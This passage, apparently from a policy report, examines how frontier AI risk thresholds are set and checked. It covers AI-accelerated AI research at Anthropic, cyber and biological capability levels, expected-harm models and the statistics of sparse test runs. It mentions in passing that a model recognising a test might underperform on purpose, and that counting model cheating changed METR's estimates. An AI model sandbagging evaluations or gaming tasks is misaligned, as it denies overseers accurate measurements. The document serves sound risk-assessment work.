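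Scores read from a chart are imprecise, but if each of the four scores in the calculation were off by up to one point, the speed-up would still be between 2.1 and 3.4.

### Whether Mythos Preview doubled the pace

The figure of 2.66 is above Anthropic's factor of two, but it covers only four and a half months, while Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. Over the longer period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, about 407 days, the score rose by 23 points, or 20.6 points a year, which is only 1.26 times the baseline.

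The difference comes from a slow stretch in 2025, when Anthropic's models gained 7 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, a slower rate than the baseline. The jump to Mythos Preview could therefore have been the start of a faster trend or a single step that made up for the slow stretch. The blogger thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single step, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's later internal models rule it out.

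In April 2026, the observed scores did not establish a doubling as Anthropic defines it. The company could still have declared one if it expected the new pace to last, because its wording covers expected as well as observed progress.

A company that kept progressing at double speed would also never cross the common threshold, because its speed-up would stay at 2. After two years, it would have gained two extra years of progress. The two wordings represent the same amount of extra progress only if the doubling lasts one year and the fivefold pace lasts three months. Missing a lasting doubling is tolerable in a minimum standard, but it makes the common rule much weaker than Anthropic's own.

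### How the baseline decides the answer

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 7.9 points a year. By the end of 2025, the industry's pace was almost double that earlier rate but barely faster than in 2024, the year OpenAI uses for comparison.

| Baseline | Points a year | Speed-up of the industry (15 points a year) | Speed-up at Mythos Preview (43.6) |
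|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Epoch's trend since April 2024 | 15 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Some of these ratios mix Epoch's index with Anthropic's, so they are rough. They still show that the choice of years can determine whether Mythos Preview falls above or below the common threshold of 5.

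Anterola and colleagues would allow measuring the trend over either 2018–2024, a period that Anthropic used in an earlier version of its policy, or 2024 alone. A longer period gives a more precise estimate of the trend, but if progress was already accelerating, it gives a lower estimate, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

Anthropic's current wording favours the higher baseline, because it requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant AI help. "Extended" means at least three generations of models, so one lucky release cannot determine the baseline. Somebody still has to decide when AI help became significant. If it was already significant in 2024, that year's rates cannot serve as the baseline, and a lower rate has to be used.

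### Separating AI from other causes

A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. In Anthropic's example of total progress, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase. Doubling that rate means two ninefold increases in one year, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

| Year | Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | Combined |
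|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| Doubled by compute alone | 27 times | 3 times | 81 times |
| Doubled by algorithms alone | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times |
| Algorithms improve at twice the pace | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |

Faster growth in compute could double the overall rate of AI progress even if AI did no research. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would multiply the overall rate by only 1.5, because total growth over the same period would rise from 9-fold to 27-fold, and 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. To double the overall rate through algorithms alone, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

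Anterola and colleagues suggest two checks on what caused a jump in scores. If training compute or the compute for experiments jumped at the same time, compute may be the cause. If models also improved unusually fast at AI research tasks, automation becomes a more likely cause. They add that faster progress may call for safeguards whatever the cause, since it gives society less time to prepare for hacking or biological weapons. But the cause matters for recursive self-improvement, because no company can increase its compute 27-fold every year for long, whereas a speed-up from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

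METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. The investigators spent 11 weeks on it and had access to staff and to scores of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

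In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says the rest of the argument is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace of progress doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. An 80% share would satisfy Anthropic's condition, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

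Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The productivity of individual researchers is a poor substitute for such an analysis. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish, or doing extra work that matters less. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its policy to clarify that it means a doubling of progress rather than productivity.

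### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Critics cite the 26% figure as a sign that Anthropic is racing ahead, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes it in a list of such complaints. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is not an independent measurement.

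When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, the model's system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Claude can do a large share of the work while speeding up research only modestly. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude does used to take 26% of research time, and Claude now does it instantly. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so research is 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, Claude would have to instantly do the work that used to take half of the time.

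The index can also understate the effect of AI. METR found that much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants, and work that a person leads does not count towards Claude's share. There is also a delay, because research that Claude led in August affects benchmark scores only when the resulting model is ready for testing. The index is therefore better as an early sign of automation than as a measure of speed.

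### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the unredacted version, and its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

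The two organisations disagreed over a difference of 0.03, far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes values above and below 2. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded from the study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects but has not observed.

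Acting on expected rates of progress reduces the delay involved in waiting for measured ones. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot test a forecast the way they can test a series of scores, and the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing material that included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the secrecy in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster.

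Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. Its plans at this point include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and AI systems that search those logs for threats. An outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards that Anthropic does not yet match. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case for safety.

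On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident.

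## From test scores to expected harm in cyber and biological risk

Anthropic's speed threshold applies to AI research. For hacking and biological weapons, companies instead set thresholds on what a model can do alone or help a person do. Testers measure these abilities with many separate tasks, so someone has to turn the results into a level.

### From many tests to one level

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a simple method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The company sorts its tasks by difficulty, runs the model on each task several times and plots the success rate at each difficulty. As with METR's time horizons, success becomes rarer as the tasks get harder. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve falls below a preset rate, such as 10%.

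Suppose two models have these success rates:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0% |

If straight lines join the points, model A's success rate falls below 10% at a difficulty of 3.9 and model B's at 4.3. The order reverses at 50%, where A's difficulty is 3.2 and B's is 2.0. A low rate suits dangers where attackers can keep trying, whereas an attacker with only one attempt would prefer model A for most targets. Irregular accepts that a single number loses some of the curve's information, but argues that decision-makers often need one.

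The result is a level for one skill, which Irregular then compares with threat models that describe particular attacks and the skills they require. Several combinations of skills may make the same attack possible, and an AI model poses the risk if it meets the minimum requirements of any one of them. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails cannot attack a large corporate network by itself, but the risk is far greater if it also has basic skill in exploiting software flaws and moving from one machine to another. A model with moderate levels in several skills can therefore be more dangerous than one with a very high level in a single skill.

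### A rule based on benchmark scores alone

A developer can also skip the threat model and attach duties directly to benchmark scores. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such a rule, meant for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A model stays under the lighter rules only if it scores below every cut-point on a list of tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming, biology, hacking and AI research. If it reaches one cut-point, the developer must take stricter measures, including testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities and halting development if the necessary protection is missing. The lighter rules also exclude models specially trained on chemical or biological data.

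METR published the template as an example draft and left the cut-points blank, but gave reference scores to help developers fill them in. On a test of biological laboratory protocols, for instance, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. METR wanted the cut-points set well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024, because it considered simple benchmarks only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

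The tests became outdated quickly. One of the hacking benchmarks METR suggested is Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4o's score in May 2024 at 12.5%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues listed a score of about 93% and rejected the benchmark as saturated. A cut-point on Cybench could still be used to identify a small developer's model that needs closer inspection, which was its purpose in the template, but it could no longer separate the most advanced models from one another.

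### Thresholds in words

The largest developers describe their thresholds in words. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in 2026.

| Company and version | Cyber threshold | Biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
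| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole technical process without human help |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
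| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026), lower | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, version 3.2, upper | None | Significantly helps, for example, teams backed by experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |

OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe abilities, while Google DeepMind's describe outcomes. Outcomes also depend on conditions outside the model, so a model can reach OpenAI's "High" level for hacking without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. At the lower biological level, the three companies' wordings roughly agree, since all three describe helping people who are neither experts nor well funded.

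Companies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes Amazon's hacking threshold, which concerns help beyond other publicly available research or tools. With a baseline like Amazon's, each new model may add only a little to what its predecessors already made possible, so a series of releases could greatly increase the danger without any one model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this, but becomes harder to reconstruct over time.

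Anthropic has had trouble applying its own biological thresholds. It considered the lower one too vague to judge confidently whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached it. Taken literally, the upper one would cover Opus 4.7 and "many models already", but Anthropic argued that this reading did not match the dangers it had in mind and expected to revise the text. OpenAI avoided a similar question by treating GPT-5 as "High" for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

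*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. For risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, the median score was 17%, and a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 39%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

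These scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which also develops quantitative risk models for AI, so their criteria naturally favour numerical thresholds. Even so, the finding fits Anthropic's difficulty with its own biological thresholds.

### Working back from expected harm

To replace a word such as "severe" with a cut-point, analysts need to estimate how much harm to expect at each test score. For the misuse of a model, they can multiply three quantities:

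expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

They calculate this once for a world without AI help and again for attackers who use the model. The difference is the harm the model adds. In an example with invented numbers, each successful attack of one kind costs $2 million, and the test has four tasks in order of difficulty.

| Hardest task the model solves | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Expected harm | Harm added by AI |
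|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1,000 | 5% | $100 million | None |
| Task 1 | 1,000 | 6% | $120 million | $20 million |
| Task 2 | 1,200 | 7% | $168 million | $68 million |
| Task 3 | 1,500 | 8% | $240 million | $140 million |
| Task 4 | 2,000 | 12% | $480 million | $380 million |

If a regulator tolerates at most $100 million of added harm a year, the cut-point is task 3. A small change in the estimates can move it. If attackers using a model that solves task 2 succeeded 9% of the time instead of 7%, the added harm would be $116 million, and the cut-point would be task 2.

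The test result in such a calculation is a key risk indicator. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets three main requirements for one. It must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Researchers must accept it as a meaningful measure, as shown by citations and use on influential leaderboards. Experts in the field must also confirm that the tasks are relevant to the steps of the attack.

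The first two requirements conflict because a test takes years to gain acceptance, and models keep improving in the meantime. Cybench met all three requirements in 2025, when the best model in the cyber study solved 55% of its tasks. A year later, it no longer met the first.

Murray and colleagues add conditions to keep the estimates manageable. They exclude tests that another AI model marks, large sets of multiple-choice questions, and tests whose tasks they cannot rank by difficulty. In the cyber study, these rules reduced two dozen benchmarks to two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the attacks require, so the researchers had to extrapolate from technical skill.

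### From a score to a probability

Nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with a model that can solve a given Cybench task, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate it. The experts assume that a particular task is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would complete one step of an attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating test results to the probability of success.

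Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone makes a second estimate. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so analysts estimate each step's chance of success, assuming the earlier steps worked, and multiply these probabilities together. For example, an attack whose four steps have probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 90% has an 18% chance of success. If a model raises one of the 50% steps to 75%, the attack's chance of success rises to 27%. If attackers have two independent ways to complete a step, the step fails only when both fail. If one way has a 40% chance of working and the other has a 30% chance, the step's chance of success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%.

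A computer then draws a value for each quantity from a randomly chosen expert's range, calculates the expected harm, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible harms, which a regulator can compare with a limit. For example, analysts could estimate the probability that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

The cyber study by Murray and colleagues covers nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to spying by states. The team invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed. These experts assessed only one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Even this required 50 sets of estimates from each expert per round. For large-scale estimates across the attack types, the team used a language model that played five different security experts.

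The language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human estimates. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, its answers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A cut-point derived from the language model's estimates could therefore be far too lenient if the human experts were right.

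The human estimates had problems too. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline without AI, which implies that a capable model would hinder criminals. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. For unbounded quantities, the experts also disagreed more on harder tasks, where a threshold for dangerous models would usually lie.

In a separate check, the SaferAI team planted three false values among twelve baseline estimates, and the expert who reviewed them objected to all three. This suggests that a knowledgeable reviewer can catch large errors. However, only one reviewer took part, and the values described attacks without AI, for which there are records.

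The study found that the best models of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. No single component (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success or damage) explained most of the increase in every case. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers still helps because critics can identify the estimate they dispute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts the SaferAI papers among the small number of publications on which the method is based.

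### A test range with 32 steps

Anterola and colleagues apply the expected-harm model to hacking with a different indicator. They use a test range from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The range simulates a corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It tests whether a model can combine skills that most hacking benchmarks test separately.

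| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, and the other models had 100 million. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview achieved full completion in 3 of 10 attempts.

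The lowest threshold in the proposal is one full completion of the range, with a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. A model that reaches it would need stronger safeguards. The argument for this rule is that no model released before 2026 had completed the range, so the first success marks a change in ability. Anyone who proposed a success rate of 5% or 20% instead would have to justify that number. Whether a handful of runs can show that a model has reached the threshold is a separate statistical question.

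Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with enough money might therefore complete the attack with a model that never did so under the test's fixed budget.

Higher cut-points would cover finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, and breaking into well-protected targets from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues want separate indicators for these abilities because models improve at them at different rates. For flaws in real software, they suggest the CyberGym benchmark. The best success rate on its full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, so it was not yet saturated. They judge that AI systems can already find unknown flaws in open-source software, since one group reported 203 confirmed cases. This is not evidence that the same systems can break into a well-defended organisation.

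The proposed common threshold would have triggered stronger safeguards for two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking, added safeguards and started a programme to give vetted users wider access. Mythos Preview completed the range three times as often as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues consider success on the range the best public proxy for this type of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed against real companies.

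### What the dollar figures rest on

The same paper also estimates the harm that models could add if anyone could use them through a public service. It starts from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. One of them is ransomware against large companies. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 10% increase in attempts because of AI, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts and $4 million of harm per success:

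0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Adding the other nine kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year for a model like Mythos Preview.

Apart from the global total and the test results, these figures are mostly assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, the harm per success and the effect of AI, and adjusted the ten categories to add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from the test range. When they instead multiply estimates for each step of an attack on a large company's network, they get 8.4%. With that value, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would be about $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion. They leave the discrepancy as an open question.

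The calculation also doesn't justify setting the threshold at the first full completion. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion under the same assumptions, because most of the estimated harm comes from simple fraud, stolen passwords and common malware. GPT-5.5, with 2 completions in 10, would add $55.9 billion. All three totals are far above the $1 billion a year the paper uses as a reference, which supports safeguards against hacking in general. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the rule rests on the change in observed ability and would stand even if the dollar figures were wrong.

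The estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders, who can use it to find flaws and block fraud. If defenders' AI cancelled half of the extra harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that extra harm, the total would be about $18 billion, still well above the reference. On the other hand, AI that works without human help could launch far more attacks than the estimate accounts for.

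### The same model under different release conditions

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public service. They use 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards, train it further and build it into their own tools. For a service restricted to vetted customers, they use 0.001 for unskilled criminals and 0.09 for state-backed attackers, who are better at posing as legitimate customers.

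| Release condition | Added harm per year for a model like Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Free download | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Service for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Use only inside the company | Less than $0.01 billion |

A capability threshold would treat all five cases alike, but a risk threshold of $1 billion would allow only the last two. To stay below the risk threshold, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's level (1 ÷ 67.9).

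Anterola and colleagues again assumed the exposure values. An auditor would need data on how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the filters, and how well the company protects the model from theft. The billion-dollar reference comes from California's law, where it applies to a single incident, while the table adds up a year of mostly small crimes. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for audits and make a strong claim only about the public service, whose expected harm exceeds the reference even at the low end of the global cost estimate. They are less sure about vetted access, because its margin below the reference depends on exposure values that nobody has measured.

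### Why biology has no equivalent test

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not derive a usable cut-point because they found no validated, unsaturated indicator that covers the whole path from idea to attack. Existing tests cover parts of that path and give conflicting impressions of the danger.

Advanced models score close to the maximum on long written questions about biological threats, so these tests no longer distinguish between them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, the best models scored about 52% and experts about 22%. That test still has room for higher scores, but it measures knowledge of laboratory work rather than the ability to do it.

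Anthropic's uplift trials measure the danger more directly by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. Anterola and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model, and participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 2 would signal concern. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

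The trials were small, and the ratios have no published confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may be due to chance. For example, if participants without a model averaged 25 points out of 100, a ratio of 1.97 would mean that those with one averaged 49.25. If the unaided group had averaged 24 instead, the ratio would have been 2.05, above the signal. A model that recognises a test might also perform worse on purpose, which would make the measured uplift too low.

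An earlier RAND Corporation trial in 2024 compared plans by teams that had only internet access with plans by teams that also had a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, though its models were much weaker than those of 2026.

The gap between knowledge and practical help plausibly arises because the early stages of the path to an attack depend mostly on information, while later ones require materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, so the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made planning certain would raise the overall chance to 1%, a small absolute increase that still doubles the expected harm. If the attack could kill very large numbers of people, even that increase may be intolerable.

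The practical barriers may also weaken, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design could turn some hands-on problems into ones that software can solve. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage can also understate the danger when an attacker has alternative routes, because an attacker who fails at one may succeed at another.

Analysts can check estimates for hacking against breach reports and records of losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost no data for checking estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Better methods of asking experts can make these estimates more consistent, but cannot show whether they are accurate.

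Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a threshold would require. Experts would estimate a range for the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the ranges. A model would cross the threshold if the overall uplift exceeded a set value, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and the uplift came from the practical stages. Experts have not yet made the estimates for those stages.

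### Combining several indicators

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that thresholds for hacking should not depend on benchmarks alone. They want to combine benchmarks with expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, studies of real attacks and information about defences. To do this, they propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain events and give each link a probability. When analysts enter new evidence, the network updates the probabilities of everything connected to it. The SaferAI cyber study also uses Bayesian networks, but takes its evidence about each factor from one benchmark.

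A small example with invented numbers shows how evidence adds up. Analysts start with a 20% probability that a model would substantially help criminals run email fraud. They expect a model with this ability to pass a certain benchmark 90% of the time, and one without it 30% of the time. The model passes, so the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

Outside experts then test the model in a realistic trial, which a capable model would pass 80% of the time and others 20%. If it passes again, and the two tests are otherwise independent, the probability that it is capable rises to 75%. A regulator could set the cut-point on this combined probability, for example at 50%, instead of on either test score.

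Independence is a strong assumption. If the model passed both tests because its training included similar exercises, the second result adds little, and the true probability may still be close to 43%. Analysts can add the shared cause to the network, but they have to think of it first and estimate how strong it is.

The same calculation can include evidence from real incidents. Jackson and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. A rule based only on benchmark scores leaves out such evidence, even though it bears directly on how much a model helps unskilled attackers.

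In a case study on fraudulent emails, Jackson and colleagues consider how convincing the emails are, how well attackers tailor them to each victim, how much of the work attackers automate, how many emails they send, and how well AI-based defences respond. They offer this as a way to build a threshold and do not propose a number. Because the threshold would be a probability of harm, analysts could replace a saturated benchmark without redefining the threshold. They would still need to estimate how results on the new benchmark relate to real attacks, and an auditor would have many more judgements to check than with a single score.

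## Deciding whether a model has reached a level

After a regulator chooses a measure and a cut-point, someone still has to decide whether a particular model has reached the level. They can make a false alarm, which puts a model in a level it has not reached, or a miss, which leaves a model below a level it has reached. Misses are usually worse, but a false alarm can trigger unnecessary safeguards that disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

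The decision also depends on the burden of proof. Under a rule-in standard, the duties apply only if the evidence shows that the model is above the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, they apply unless the evidence shows that it is below. Strong evidence gives the same result under both standards, but when the evidence is too weak to show either, the duties apply only under the rule-out standard.

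### Guard bands

Inspectors who check products against legal limits have the same problem, because every measuring instrument has some error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out their options. The simplest rule is to compare the measured value with the limit and ignore the error. Under this rule, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% for a value very close to the limit.

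A guard band is a margin between the limit and the value at which the inspector acts. Suppose a product must stay below a limit T, and the measurement has a standard uncertainty u (the typical size of its error). If the inspector accepts only products that measure below T − 2u, and errors follow a bell curve, an accepted product has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

Police put the margin on the other side of the limit because they want clear evidence before they punish a driver. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads at least 107 km/h. This margin reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely, while the inspector's margin does the opposite.

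METR's time horizons show how much the choice matters for AI. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. If a regulator set the threshold at 16 hours without a guard band, the model would be above it, but only by a small fraction of the measurement error. With a guard band, the regulator could rule the model in only if the whole interval were above 16 hours, and rule it out only if the whole interval were below, so it could do neither.

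The interval runs from about half to 3.2 times the estimate, so the guard band has to be a factor instead of a fixed number of hours. If other models' intervals were equally wide in proportion, the regulator could rule out only models with estimates below 5 hours (16 ÷ 3.2) and rule in only those above about 33 hours (16 × 2.05). In practice, weaker models have narrower intervals. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro end between 10.4 and 13.6 hours, so the regulator could rule out all four. Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval is 5.3 to 60.6 hours, would remain undecided along with Mythos Preview.

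An estimate of 33 hours would not settle whether a model has reached this threshold either, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The duties at this threshold might therefore never apply to any model under a rule-in standard, whereas they would already apply to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview under a rule-out standard.

A guard band covers only the errors someone has estimated. The OIML guide assumes the inspector has already corrected for every known systematic effect. For AI models, such effects can be larger than the interval. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how analysts counted cheating.

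### What ten runs can show

Some thresholds depend on whether a model can complete one difficult task at all, such as the 32-step attack in the UK AI Security Institute's test range. Runs are expensive, so testers often do only ten.

If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be substantial. A model that succeeds 26% of the time fails ten times in a row with a probability of 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten failures therefore rule out only rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. In general, n failures in a row rule out rates above

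1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To rule out a success rate of 5% or higher with 95% confidence, testers need 59 runs without a success. At the test range's budget of 100 million tokens per run, that is 5.9 billion tokens. If the model succeeds once, they need 93 runs in total.

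Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, none of which completed the range. But Opus 4.5 had 15 runs and the others had 10 each, so the results only support a rate below 18% for Opus 4.5 and below 26% for the other two. The true success rates of all three models could be several times the listed figure.

A small number of runs can also make a weak model look strong. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

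### A rule that one lucky run can trigger

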